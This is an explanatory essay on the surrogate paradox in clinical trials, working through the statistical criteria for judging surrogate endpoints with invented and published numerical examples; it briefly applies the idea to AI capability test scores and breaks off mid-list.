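# The surrogate paradox and the mechanism-specific validity of surrogates

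## What is a surrogate, and what does it have to get right?

A surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters when judging a treatment. For example, doctors use blood pressure to judge whether a drug prevents strokes, and tumour shrinkage to judge whether a cancer drug prolongs life. Most of the theory comes from medical statistics, where surrogates have sometimes been badly misleading. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively related to the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. This happened with two drugs that steadied patients' heart rhythms but raised their death rate. A surrogate can also predict outcomes only for treatments that act in a particular way, which is called mechanism-specific validity.

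By convention, A stands for the treatment (1 for people who get it, 0 for the control group), S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, adopt the test that an outcome must directly capture how a patient "feels, functions or survives". Death, a painful fracture and a stroke meet this test, but a cholesterol level does not, because patients can't feel it and it matters only for what it may predict.

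Researchers usually accept a substitute to save time. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose cells carry too much of a growth receptor, about 13 years pass before a fifth of patients have died, but only about six before a fifth have relapsed or died (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, 2022). A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore produce results in roughly half the time. In other diseases the obstacle is cost or discomfort. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) mentions fatty liver disease, where a blood test could spare patients, many of them children, a liver biopsy. Some outcomes are also rare. In a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming described a drug meant to stop gut bacteria from causing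 bloodstream infections. A trial that counted the infections would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were tempted to count patients whose guts had been cleared of the bacteria instead.

Regulators sometimes approve drugs based on surrogates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a trial showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but Hsiao and colleagues write that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and that the manufacturer withdrew it. A trial that is smaller and shorter because it uses a surrogate also collects less information about harm, as Fleming and Powers point out, so it is less likely to reveal that a drug is harmful.

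### Two claims that sound alike

People who defend a surrogate usually say that it "predicts" the outcome, which can mean two things. It can mean that people with a better S tend to have a better Y. Statisticians call this the individual-level association, and any good set of patient records can establish it. It can also mean that a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on Y. This is the trial-level association, and establishing it takes a collection of randomised trials that measured both S and Y. A doctor who wants to tell a patient what to expect needs only the individual-level association, but a regulator who wants to approve a drug based on its effect on S needs the trial-level association.

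Fleming and his colleague David DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a phrase the field still repeats. Fleming's favourite example comes from HIV. CD4 cells are immune cells whose number falls as the infection advances, and pregnant women with high CD4 counts are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Giving a woman interleukin-2 late in pregnancy raises her CD4 count, but according to Fleming it doesn't make her baby safer, because the count was never what protected babies. Women with little virus in their blood have high counts and seldom transmit the virus, but interleukin-2 raises the count without reducing the amount of virus.

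### The same example in numbers

An invented trial illustrates the tools for making this exact. Half the women have a low viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and half have a high one. The treatment adds 200 to every woman's CD4 count and does nothing else. Y is the number of babies per hundred who escape infection, so higher is better for both CD4 count and Y.

| Viral load | CD4 without treatment (S0) | CD4 with treatment (S1) | Uninfected babies per 100, without treatment (Y0) | Uninfected babies per 100, with treatment (Y1) |
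| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 600 | 800 | 95 | 95 |
| High | 300 | 500 | 75 | 75 |
| All women | 450 | 650 | 85 | 85 |

The four columns are potential outcomes. Each woman has an S1, the count she would have with the treatment, and an S0, the count she would have without it. Y1 and Y0 are the corresponding outcomes for her baby. The treatment's effect is S1 − S0 on the surrogate and Y1 − Y0 on the outcome. The average causal effects are the means of these differences over everyone, written E(S1 − S0) and E(Y1 − Y0). Here they are 200 cells and zero, respectively.

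No one ever sees the whole table, because each woman either gets the treatment or does not. Randomisation solves part of this problem. If a coin toss decides who is treated, the two arms will contain about the same mix of low and high viral loads, and the difference between the arms' averages (650 against 450, 85 against 85) estimates the average causal effect. If doctors instead gave the drug only to the women with high viral loads, 75 babies per hundred would be uninfected in the treated group against 95 in the untreated group, and the drug would look harmful even though it is not.

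*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a trial shows how S and Y are distributed in each arm but never how one person's two potential outcomes are related. Equal totals of 85 could mean that the drug made no difference to any baby, or that it prevented infection in 15 babies in every hundred and caused it in another 15 who would have escaped. The trial data would look the same either way, so any statement about how well S tracks the benefit to individual patients rests on an assumption that no trial of this design can check.

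Suppose an analyst has data only on the untreated women. Among them, 300 more CD4 cells go with 20 more uninfected babies per hundred. The analyst would therefore expect a treatment that adds 200 cells to prevent about 13 infections per hundred babies, but it prevents none. The correlation is due to confounding, because viral load affects both S and Y, making them move together although neither affects the other. Randomising the treatment does not remove this confounding, which is probably the point people most often miss. Only the drug is assigned at random, and CD4 count still depends on viral load, so the misleading correlation is present in both arms of even a perfectly conducted trial.

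S can also be a misleading guide to Y when the treatment has a direct effect, meaning an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. Suppose the drug is also toxic to five babies in every hundred. The CD4 count still rises by 200 and is still associated with better outcomes within each arm, but the drug's overall effect is harmful. Now suppose the drug instead protects nine babies in every hundred through a route unrelated to CD4. S and Y both improve, so CD4 looks like a good surrogate even though it played no part in the benefit.

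In the simplest case, where effects add up in straight lines, both problems fit in one equation:

E(Y1 − Y0) = b × E(S1 − S0) + d

Here b is how much a one-unit change in S causes Y to change, and d is the direct effect. Because of confounding, the slope in the patient records is a poor estimate of b. In the invented trial, that slope is 20 babies per 300 cells, but b is actually zero. A study that measures only S provides no information about d.

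### What the HIV data add

Fleming and Powers write that interleukin-2 "would not impact" transmission but cite no trial that tested this, so their example is best read as an argument from biology. But the correlation between mothers' CD4 counts and transmission is real. Sripan, Le Coeur and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling of In-Utero and Intra-Partum Transmissions to Evaluate the Efficacy of Interventions*, analysed 3,759 mothers and their infants from three Thai trials. Before any adjustment, each additional 100 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre was associated with 12% lower odds of infection in the womb and 17% lower odds of infection during delivery.

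Viral load mostly accounts for the link between CD4 count and infection in the womb, since the best-fitting model included only the mother's initial viral load and the length of her treatment. It does not seem to account for the link with infection during delivery. After adjustment for viral load, premature birth and a preventive dose of nevirapine, each additional 100 CD4 cells was still associated with about 21% lower odds of infection. Perhaps CD4 count reflects another aspect of the mother's health that matters to the baby. Or perhaps the adjustment was incomplete, since 65% of the women had only one viral load measurement and the researchers had to estimate the load at delivery from a model. In either case, we still don't know what would happen if a drug raised the count, which is Fleming's question.

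Fleming and Powers suggest that viral load would be a more reliable guide, and *Understanding Viral and Immune Interplay During Vertical Transmission of HIV*, a 2021 review, calls it the strongest known predictor of transmission. But viral load can still miss a drug's direct effects. The same review reports that zidovudine, an early HIV drug, cut transmission by nearly 70% in its landmark trial. In the Thai data, it reduced the mother's viral load less than threefold, which Sripan and colleagues call a slight effect. They explain that zidovudine crosses the placenta and protects the baby both before and after exposure to the virus. Judging the drug by viral load would therefore have greatly underestimated how well it prevents transmission.

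The reverse happened with lopinavir/ritonavir, a combination that crosses the placenta poorly. Adding it to zidovudine lowered viral load at delivery about 150-fold, and the researchers credit it with a large effect on infection during delivery. But it did not detectably reduce infection in the womb any further, where a treatment with only a small effect on viral load had protected babies very well. Only 145 of the Thai women took lopinavir/ritonavir, so the data could have missed a modest benefit in the womb.

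### Measuring the gap across trials

With enough trials, researchers can measure the trial-level association directly. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on S along one axis and its effect on Y along the other. R² is the share of the variation in effects on Y that the effects on S account for. An R² of 1 means that the points lie on a line, and an R² of 0 means that knowing the effect on S doesn't help predict the effect on Y.

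Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates from breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, which means that a pathologist finds no invasive tumour in the tissue removed at surgery after drug treatment. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). This is a strong individual-level association, but the trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce better long-term results.

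The other surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive disease, with 21,480 patients, it correlated at 0.90 with overall survival among individuals, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. So the individual-level and trial-level associations can agree. But disease-free survival already includes death and is close to the outcome it stands in for. Fleming told the Institute of Medicine forum, about a similar result in colon cancer, that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least".

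Critics of the 0.03 estimate object that 12 trials are few, that the analysis mixed different types of breast cancer, and that the treatments varied widely. These are fair complaints about the estimate's precision, since its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.25. Some critics also proposed accepting complete response on the individual-level association alone, but a weak test of the trial-level association does not make the individual-level association sufficient. Buyse and colleagues also describe a non-biological cause of low trial-level association. Doctors who see that a tumour has not disappeared may prescribe stronger drugs after surgery. If those drugs work, the patients on the worse initial treatment catch up, and a surrogate that does lie between treatment and survival looks useless.

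### Three kinds of surrogate

Why a measurement goes along with the outcome matters a good deal for what it can do, and there are three main possibilities.

A surrogate may lie on the causal path, meaning that the treatment changes S and the change in S changes Y. Viral load at delivery is a plausible example. The main danger in this case is a direct effect, since the treatment may also affect Y in ways that don't involve S.

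A surrogate may instead be a proxy for something on the path. Prostate tumours can kill, and bigger ones tend to release more prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood, but the protein itself does not cause death. A drug that shrinks the tumour will lower PSA and may lengthen life, so PSA can be informative about that drug. A drug that only stopped the tumour from releasing the protein would also lower PSA, but it would not help the patient.

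The surrogate may instead be purely prognostic. It predicts which patients are likely to do well or badly, but the treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the treatment's effect on patients' outcomes. If Fleming is right about the biology, the CD4 count of a woman on interleukin-2 is an example.

Fleming takes a narrower view. He told the forum that a surrogate must lie on the causal pathway of the disease, which would rule out proxies altogether. That seems too strict. Buyse and colleagues note that a high trial-level association is useful for prediction even though it does not guarantee that the surrogate is on the causal path. For a proxy to work, the treatment must change it by changing what it stands for.

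The three labels therefore apply to a surrogate and a treatment together. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus, and the CD4 count recovers as a result, so a rising count in patients taking them is a slow and indirect sign that the drugs are suppressing the virus. When interleukin-2 raises the count, the rise is not a sign of viral suppression.

The same distinction may apply to a capability proxy, a test score that people use to judge what an AI system could do, or help someone do, in the world. The score depends partly on the elicitation method, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget or further training that testers use to draw out performance. The outcome of interest is often uplift, the difference between what people achieve on a task with the system and what people achieve without it. Systems with higher scores may well provide more uplift, but that doesn't show that a new design,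 or a new way of running the test, will raise uplift if it raises the score.

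## How can a treatment improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome?

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the surrogate paradox its first definition. Higher values of S and Y are better, and three things are true of the averages:

1. The treatment raises the surrogate: E(S1 − S0) > 0.
2. Raising the surrogate raises the outcome.
3. The treatment lowers the outcome: E(Y1 − Y0) < 0.

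These conditions are compatible, though they sound contradictory. Suppose exercise improves sleep and better sleep improves mood. Exercise must then improve mood if it affects mood only through sleep and works the same way in everyone. But exercise may also leave people sore, which could worsen their mood, or it may improve sleep mainly in people whose mood doesn't depend on sleep. Exercise can therefore fail to improve mood on average, even if it improves sleep on average and better sleep improves mood on average.

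Condition 2 means that raising S alone, with everything else unchanged, would improve Y on average, which is a stronger requirement than correlation. In the invented CD4 trial, raising the surrogate helped nobody because the surrogate had no effect on the outcome. But Chen and colleagues showed that a treatment can harm patients even when it raises a surrogate that benefits them. The signs of the effects of A on S and of S on Y therefore don't determine the sign of the effect of A on Y. Chen and colleagues called a surrogate consistent if this reversal cannot happen.

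Many later papers, such as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), use a looser definition that replaces condition 2 with a positive association between S and Y. This definition covers more cases, because S can be associated with good outcomes even if raising it does harm. It is also closer to practice, since researchers can usually observe the association but can't raise S by itself.

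### What has to be present

Tyler VanderWeele, a biostatistician, showed in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) that the paradox requires at least one of three things:

- The treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate.
- Confounding distorts the relation between surrogate and outcome.
- The treatment raises the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate helps.

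To see why, suppose that none of them is present. Without a direct effect, the treatment can change Y only by changing S. Without confounding, people who move to a new level of S do as well, on average, as the people who were already there. Suppose also that the treatment raises the chance of exceeding every level of S in every subgroup, a condition called distributional monotonicity. If outcomes improve with each step up in S, the treatment must then improve the average outcome.

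Almost any drug has some direct effect on the outcome, and almost any surrogate shares some causes with the outcome. Usually this makes a forecast based on the surrogate too optimistic or too pessimistic without reversing its sign. The sign reverses only if the error is larger than the predicted benefit.

### Direct effects and confounding in a linear model

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, used a linear model to show how direct effects and confounding can each cause the paradox. It has two equations:

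S = γA + u

Y = αA + βS + v

Here γ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate S, β is the change in the outcome Y caused by a one-unit increase in S, and α is the treatment's direct effect on Y. u and v stand for everything else that affects S and Y, respectively. If S and Y have a common cause, u and v are correlated, and δ is the average increase in v associated with a one-unit increase in u. Without such confounding, δ is zero.

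Substituting the first equation into the second gives the treatment's total effect:

Y = αA + β(γA + u) + v = (α + βγ)A + βu + v

Moving A from 0 to 1 therefore changes Y by α + βγ. This is the earlier equation for E(Y1 − Y0), with β in place of b and α in place of d.

To find the association between S and Y, consider only the people in one arm. They all have the same A, so S differs between them only because u does. A person whose S is one unit higher has a Y that is β higher because of S itself, and δ higher on average because of the common cause. The slope in that arm is β + δ. (In pooled data from both arms the slope would generally be different, because the treatment is itself a common cause of S and Y.)

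Under the looser definition, the paradox occurs when γ and β + δ are both positive and α + βγ is negative. Two invented cases meet this description in different ways:

| Case | γ | β | δ | α | Association, β + δ | Total effect, α + βγ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing direct effect | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Confounding | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Suppose Y is measured in months of life. In the direct-effect case, the drug raises S by two points, and each point adds a month of life. Patients therefore gain two months through the surrogate but lose three to the drug's toxicity, so they die a month earlier than they would have without it. There is no confounding, and the association between S and Y correctly reflects how much each point of S extends life. Predicting a benefit from S alone is wrong here because it leaves out the toxicity.

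In the confounding case, each point of S shortens life by half a month. But healthier people tend to have a higher S, and their better health goes with an extra month of life per point. In patient records, people therefore live half a month longer for each additional point. The drug raises S by one point without making anyone healthier, which shortens life by half a month. Its direct effect adds back only 0.2 months, and because that effect is beneficial, it can't cause the reversal.

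An analyst with a trial that measured only S, plus a good set of patient records, would probably multiply the two slopes and forecast a benefit of (β + δ)γ. Subtracting the true effect, α + βγ, leaves an error of

δγ − α

The forecast is 2 months in the direct-effect case and 0.5 months in the confounding case, so the errors are 3 and 0.8 months respectively. Neither the trial nor the records can reveal the error, because the trial estimates only γ and the records estimate only β + δ.

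A large effect on the surrogate, S, is reassuring despite these uncertainties only if there is good reason to believe that S itself is beneficial. In the direct-effect case, a drug with the same toxicity that raised S by four points instead of two would lengthen life by a month. In the confounding case, however, a drug that raised S by two points instead of one would shorten life by 0.8 months instead of 0.3.

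The confounding case does not meet Chen and colleagues' stricter definition, because raising S harms patients. Confounding can't produce their version of the paradox in this model, because if β and γ are both positive, only a negative α can make the total effect negative. But the model assumes that everyone responds to the treatment, and to S, in the same way. When people respond differently, a common cause can produce the paradox even if raising S helps everyone.

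### Perfect correlation doesn't help

The paradox can occur even when the surrogate is perfectly correlated with the outcome. Baker and Kramer (2003) wrote *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* to correct the belief, which they considered common among medical researchers, that only mediocre surrogates have this problem. They imagined a trial in which S and Y are perfectly correlated within each arm, so that anyone who knew a patient's S and the line relating S to Y in that patient's arm could calculate Y exactly.

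Even when S and Y are perfectly correlated within each arm, the two arms can lie on different lines. This happens in the direct-effect case above if v is zero. Untreated patients lie on the line Y = S, and treated patients lie on the line Y = S − 3. If treatment raises the average S from 10 to 12, the average Y falls from 10 to 9.

In Baker and Kramer's example, the lines relating the surrogate S to the outcome have different slopes in the two groups, and high values are bad. Suppose each unit of S corresponds to one unit of harm in the control group and two in the treated group. If the treatment lowers the average S from 10 to 6, average harm rises from 10 to 12. A researcher who measures only S in a new trial cannot see that the treated patients are on a steeper line.

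The surrogate would lead to the right conclusion if the two lines coincided, or if researchers could predict both lines accurately from earlier trials. Baker and Kramer thought such predictions would seldom be accurate enough. They argued that even with huge trials and no sampling error, each earlier trial would probably yield a different line because it tested a different intervention.

### Improving the surrogate in the wrong people

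Baker and Kramer also explain how a slope can differ between the arms. In two trials, aspirin reduced the number of adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. This doesn't show that aspirin prevents bowel cancer, even if every such cancer begins as an adenoma, because adenomas vary. Borrowing an idea from Schatzkin and Gail, Baker and Kramer divide them into "bad" ones that can become cancerous and "innocent" ones that can't.

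In a hypothetical group of 100 untreated people, 40 have an adenoma. Ten of those 40 have one that can become cancerous, and three of the ten get cancer. A drug that prevented the harmless adenomas in 20 people would improve the surrogate by halving the number of people with adenomas, but three people would still get cancer.

This kind of mismatch alone makes a treatment useless rather than harmful. To worsen the outcome, the treatment must also have a harmful direct effect. If the drug also made the remaining bad adenomas a little more dangerous, so that four in ten became cancerous, there would be four cancers instead of three, with half as many adenomas. The direct effect would not need to be large, since there is no benefit for it to outweigh. Baker and Kramer point to a similar shift in a trial of finasteride, where fewer men on the drug had prostate cancer but a larger share of the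 cancers were high-grade.

A mismatch can also reverse the sign without any direct effect or confounding, if the treatment lowers S in some of the people who need it most. VanderWeele's example has a surrogate with three levels, coded 0, 1 and 2. The treatment raises S by 0.3 on average and lowers Y by 0.13. The following population of 100 people has the same effects:

| People | S without treatment | S with treatment | Good outcomes without treatment | Good outcomes with treatment |
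| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| All 100 | average 0.7 | average 1.0 | 23 | 10 |

The chance of a good outcome depends only on S. It is zero at level 0, 10% at level 1 and 100% at level 2, so a higher S is always better. The treatment moves everyone to level 1. Of 100 people, 50 go up a level and 20 go down a level, so the average S rises by 0.3. But there are only five more good outcomes among the people who go up and 18 fewer among those who go down, a net loss of 13.

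Distributional monotonicity fails here because the treatment raises the share of people who reach at least level 1 from 50% to 100% but lowers the share who reach level 2 from 20% to zero. The average of S is the sum of these shares, so it doesn't show that they move in opposite directions.

If a surrogate S has only two levels, and there is neither a direct effect nor confounding, a treatment can't improve S and worsen the outcome Y. The effect on Y is the change in the share of people with S = 1, multiplied by how much better people do with S = 1 than with S = 0. If both are positive, so is the effect. With three levels there are two steps, and the treatment can move some people up one step and others down the other.

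VanderWeele then recodes the levels of S from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10. The order of the levels and what happens to each patient stay the same, but the average S in the population above now falls from 2.3 without treatment to 1.0 with it. The paradox disappears because the surrogate and the outcome now both get worse.

The new coding changes how much each step counts in the average. Coding the levels 0, 1 and 2 gives the two steps equal weight, though the upper one is worth nine times as much to a patient as the lower one. The new coding matches the outcomes exactly, since the chance of a good outcome at each level is a tenth of its code. So whether a treatment "improves" a surrogate on average can depend on a choice of numbers that has nothing to do with the treatment. Many clinical scales run from mild to severe in numbered grades, often without a strong reason to think that each step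 matters as much as the next.

Recoding doesn't help much, though, because researchers would have to know how much each step matters to the outcome to choose the right codes, and if they knew that, they would have less need for a rough average. But the change in the average can be trusted to have the right sign if the treatment raises the chance of exceeding every level of S, since the average then rises under any coding that keeps the levels in order. If the treatment raises the chance of exceeding some levels and lowers it for others, some such codings make the average rise and others make it fall.

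### Chen and colleagues' table

Chen and colleagues constructed a numerical example in which the surrogate has only two levels, so recoding it can't remove the reversal. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the example. The treatment is a drug for irregular heartbeat, the surrogate S is a corrected heart rhythm, and the outcome Y is survival. The drug affects survival only through heart rhythm. An unmeasured trait, U, equals 1 in 70% of patients and 0 in the other 30%.

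| Group | Share of patients | Effect of treatment on S | Effect of S on Y | Effect of treatment on Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U = 1 | 0.7 | +0.97 | +0.01 | +0.010 |
| U = 0 | 0.3 | −0.19 | +0.98 | −0.186 |
| All patients | 1.0 | +0.622 | +0.301 | −0.049 |

The effects are changes in probability. In the smaller group, for example, the drug lowers the chance of a good rhythm from 0.98 to 0.79. Within each group, the drug's effect on survival is the product of the other two effects, because the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm (S). The bottom row is the weighted average of the two groups. All three of Chen and colleagues' conditions hold in that row: the drug improves heart rhythm, a good rhythm improves survival, and the drug reduces survival.

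Out of 1,000 patients, 700 are in the larger group, where the drug gives 679 more people a good rhythm. A good rhythm raises each person's chance of survival by only one percentage point, so about seven more people survive. In the smaller group of 300, the drug leaves 57 fewer people with a good rhythm. Survival in this group depends almost entirely on rhythm, so about 56 more people die. Overall, 622 more people have a good rhythm, but about 49 fewer survive.

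Someone who knew only the two averages would multiply 0.622 by 0.301 and expect 187 more survivors. But an average of products isn't the product of the averages. The two differ by the covariance, which measures how the effects vary together across groups:

average effect on Y = (average effect on S × average effect of S on Y) + covariance

−0.049 = 0.187 − 0.236

The covariance is negative because the drug improves heart rhythm most in the patients who benefit least from that improvement. In this example, the covariance is large enough to outweigh the expected benefit.

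These numbers are extreme. Nobody has found a group of patients whose rhythm adds one point to their chance of survival alongside another whose rhythm adds 98. The table proves that the paradox is possible under the strict definition, even without a direct effect, but it is not evidence of how often drugs behave this way.

Yin and colleagues attribute the surrogate paradox to unobserved confounding, as do Ju and Geng (2010) in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*. This explanation fits the table, since U influences both heart rhythm and survival. Within each group, the drug's effects on the surrogate and on survival go in the same direction. If doctors could measure U, they would see the drug worsen the surrogate in the smaller group and correctly predict that it harms those patients.

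In VanderWeele's scheme, the table also shows a failure of distributional monotonicity. The drug raises the chance of a good rhythm among patients as a whole but lowers it in the smaller group, which is why the definition has to include every subgroup. If the drug had no effect on rhythm in the smaller group and everything else in the table stayed the same, U would still be an unmeasured common cause, and a forecast of 187 or more extra survivors would still be far too high. But about seven more people would survive, so the forecast would have the right sign.

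Both diagnoses are therefore correct, and removing either ingredient removes the reversal. If rhythm mattered equally to everyone, with an effect of 0.301 in both groups, the drug would save 187 people even though it worsened the rhythm of some. VanderWeele's description seems more useful to me, because an unmeasured common cause is nearly always possible and hard to address. Whether a drug could worsen the surrogate in some kinds of patient is a narrower question. Pharmacologists may have an idea of the answer, and a trial can check it, at least for traits that doctors have recorded.

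### Good averages that hide harm

Everything so far concerns average effects, and an average can improve while many people get worse. For instance, a drug might lengthen average survival while reducing the share of patients who survive the first month. Ju and Geng proposed comparing whole distributions instead. They showed that a surrogate can avoid the paradox for average effects and still give the wrong sign for the treatment's effect on part of the distribution.

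In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) consider how many individuals a treatment harms. If the treatment lowers S in at most a share c₁ of people, and a higher S harms at most a share c₂, one would expect the treatment to harm no more than c₁ + c₂. They call it the individual surrogate paradox when the treatment harms a larger share. With both limits at 5%, for example, the paradox would occur if the treatment harmed more than 10% of people.

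In the simplest version, both shares are zero, so the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate hurts nobody. The treatment can still harm people in other ways. Ma and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which helps people with a certain heart rhythm disorder live longer by preventing strokes. But it can also cause serious bleeding, which may kill some of those who take it.

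Splitting one person's total effect into two parts shows where the harm must come from. Write Y(a, s) for the outcome a person would have with treatment a and surrogate level s. Then

Y1 − Y0 = [Y(1, S1) − Y(1, S0)] + [Y(1, S0) − Y(0, S0)]

The first bracket is what the person gains from the change in S, and the second is the direct effect. If the treatment never lowers S and a higher S never does harm, the first bracket can't be negative, so anyone the treatment harms must have a negative direct effect. Because this reasoning applies to a single person, the harm can't come from averaging over different people or from a misleading correlation between patients.

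Ma and colleagues constructed an example with a yes-or-no surrogate and outcome to show how many people a treatment can harm even when it helps on average. The treatment lowers nobody's surrogate, and a higher surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse. The treatment also raises the share of good outcomes by three percentage points, so there is no paradox in the averages. But it turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of people, and does the reverse for 26.5%. As in the CD4 example, a randomised trial would show the overall gain but not how many people the treatment harmed.

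## Do the usual tests of a surrogate rule this out?

Most of the criteria researchers use to accept a surrogate don't rule out the paradox. Prentice's criterion, the proportion explained and the proportion mediated test whether the treatment's effect on the outcome runs through the surrogate. Principal surrogacy and the trial-level R² assess whether effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are associated. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that neither approach fully excludes the paradox.

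VanderWeele's three-level example shows why. The treatment raises the average surrogate by 0.3 but costs 13 good outcomes per hundred people. A large trial that measured both S and Y would find this:

| Level of S | Share of control group | Share of treated group | Good outcomes at this level, controls | Good outcomes at this level, treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | nobody at this level |
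| 1 | 30% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 100% | nobody at this level |

### Does the effect run through the surrogate?

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition that the field widely adopted. S is a surrogate for Y if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. To make this checkable, he required that

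P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In other words, once we know the value of a patient's surrogate, S, knowing which treatment the patient had gives us no more information about the outcome, Y. S must also carry some information about Y.

This requirement is hard to meet. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in mammography trials. Screening would have to make no difference to the death rate either among women with an advanced diagnosis or among women without one. So the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that the cancers it includes are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women.

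The criterion does rule out some bad surrogates, including CD4 count in the invented trial of interleukin-2. Among women with 500 cells, those treated have 75 uninfected babies per hundred, while those untreated would have about 88, judging by the line between the two untreated groups.

But the three-level example passes. Level 1 is the only level with people from both arms, and 10% of those in each arm do well. The treatment changes both S and Y, so a test on S correctly shows that the treatment has an effect. Prentice deliberately required no more than this. He thought a qualitative link would be easier to apply than one that predicted the size of the effect, and his definition concerns whether there is an effect, not its direction.

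Researchers can check the criterion in any trial that measured both S and Y by testing whether treatment still predicts Y after adjustment for S. A small trial may miss a remaining effect, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Since few surrogates pass exactly, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 measuring how nearly they do:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of A on Y after adjusting for S) ÷ (effect of A on Y)

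In the three-level example, the total effect is −0.13. If the analyst treats the levels of S as separate categories, the adjusted effect is zero, so the surrogate explains 100% of the effect. If the analyst instead enters S as a number and fits a straight line, the adjusted effect is −0.26 and the proportion explained is about −100%. The same trial can therefore make the surrogate look perfect or terrible, depending on a modelling choice that many papers would mention only in passing.

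The proportion mediated is the causal version of the same idea. It uses the part of each person's effect that comes from the change in S:

proportion mediated = E[Y(1, S1) − Y(1, S0)] ÷ E(Y1 − Y0)

The proportion is also 100% in the three-level example, because all of the harm comes through the surrogate. A proportion can't reveal the problem here, since the numerator and denominator are both negative.

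The two proportions can differ greatly when there is confounding. Ma and colleagues give a linear example in which a drug raises everyone's S by 1 and each unit of S adds 1 to Y, but the drug's direct effect subtracts 2, so everyone ends up worse off by 1. A hidden trait also raises S and lowers Y. An untreated person with the same S as a treated person must have more of this trait, and the extra amount lowers Y by 2 on average, exactly as much as the drug's direct effect does. People with the same S therefore have the same average Y in both arms. Prentice's criterion holds and the proportion explained is 100%, although the proportion mediated is −100%.

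So Prentice's criterion can hold even when a drug's direct effect harms every patient. Patient records would give some warning in this case, because the hidden trait makes people with a higher S do worse. The proportion mediated would too, but estimating it requires knowing how S affects Y, which a randomised trial doesn't show when S and Y have unmeasured common causes.

### Comparing people whose surrogate responds in the same way

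Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected in 2002 that Prentice's criterion compares the wrong people. Treatment affects S, so treated and untreated people who end up with the same S may have been quite different to begin with, as they are in the linear example. Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping people by both potential values of the surrogate, S0 and S1, which the treatment can't alter. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on Y among people whose surrogate it leaves unchanged:

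E(Y1 − Y0 | S1 = S0 = s) = 0 for every s

Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call this average causal necessity, because a change in S is necessary for an average change in Y. The three-level example passes this test too. The treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged in 30 people out of 100, and three of those 30 do well with or without the treatment. The criterion places no restriction on the other 70, who account for all the harm.

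Gilbert and Hudgens therefore added a second requirement, average causal sufficiency. Its one-sided form requires the treatment to improve the average outcome in every group whose surrogate it raises by more than some constant C. They also proposed plotting the treatment's average effect on Y for each pair (S1, S0), and they call this plot the causal effect predictiveness surface. For a good surrogate, the surface is near zero where S1 equals S0 and moves further from zero as the difference between them grows.

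Even the stronger definition doesn't exclude the paradox alone. In the three-level example, people whose surrogate rises do better on average, so one-sided sufficiency holds with C = 0, but the losses among people whose surrogate falls outweigh these gains. To exclude a reversal, we also need the treatment not to lower anyone's surrogate. Then, with C = 0, every group has either no average effect or a beneficial one, so the overall average effect can't be negative.

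Data can't confirm any of this directly, because no one's S0 and S1 can both be observed. But vaccine trials come close to showing both. People who get a placebo in an HIV vaccine trial have almost no HIV-specific immune response, so S0 is at the bottom of the scale for practically everyone, and the vaccine can't lower it. S1 is measured in the vaccinated group. Gilbert and Hudgens predict the placebo group's S1 from a trait measured before vaccination, assuming that this trait is unrelated to infection once S1 is known.

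### Is the average to blame?

Marshall Joffe, a biostatistician who commented on VanderWeele's paper, objected that the three-level surrogate actually works very well. The mistake is to summarise it by its average. An analyst who uses the whole distribution of S can multiply the share of people at each level by the chance of a good outcome at that level:

- Treated: 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10
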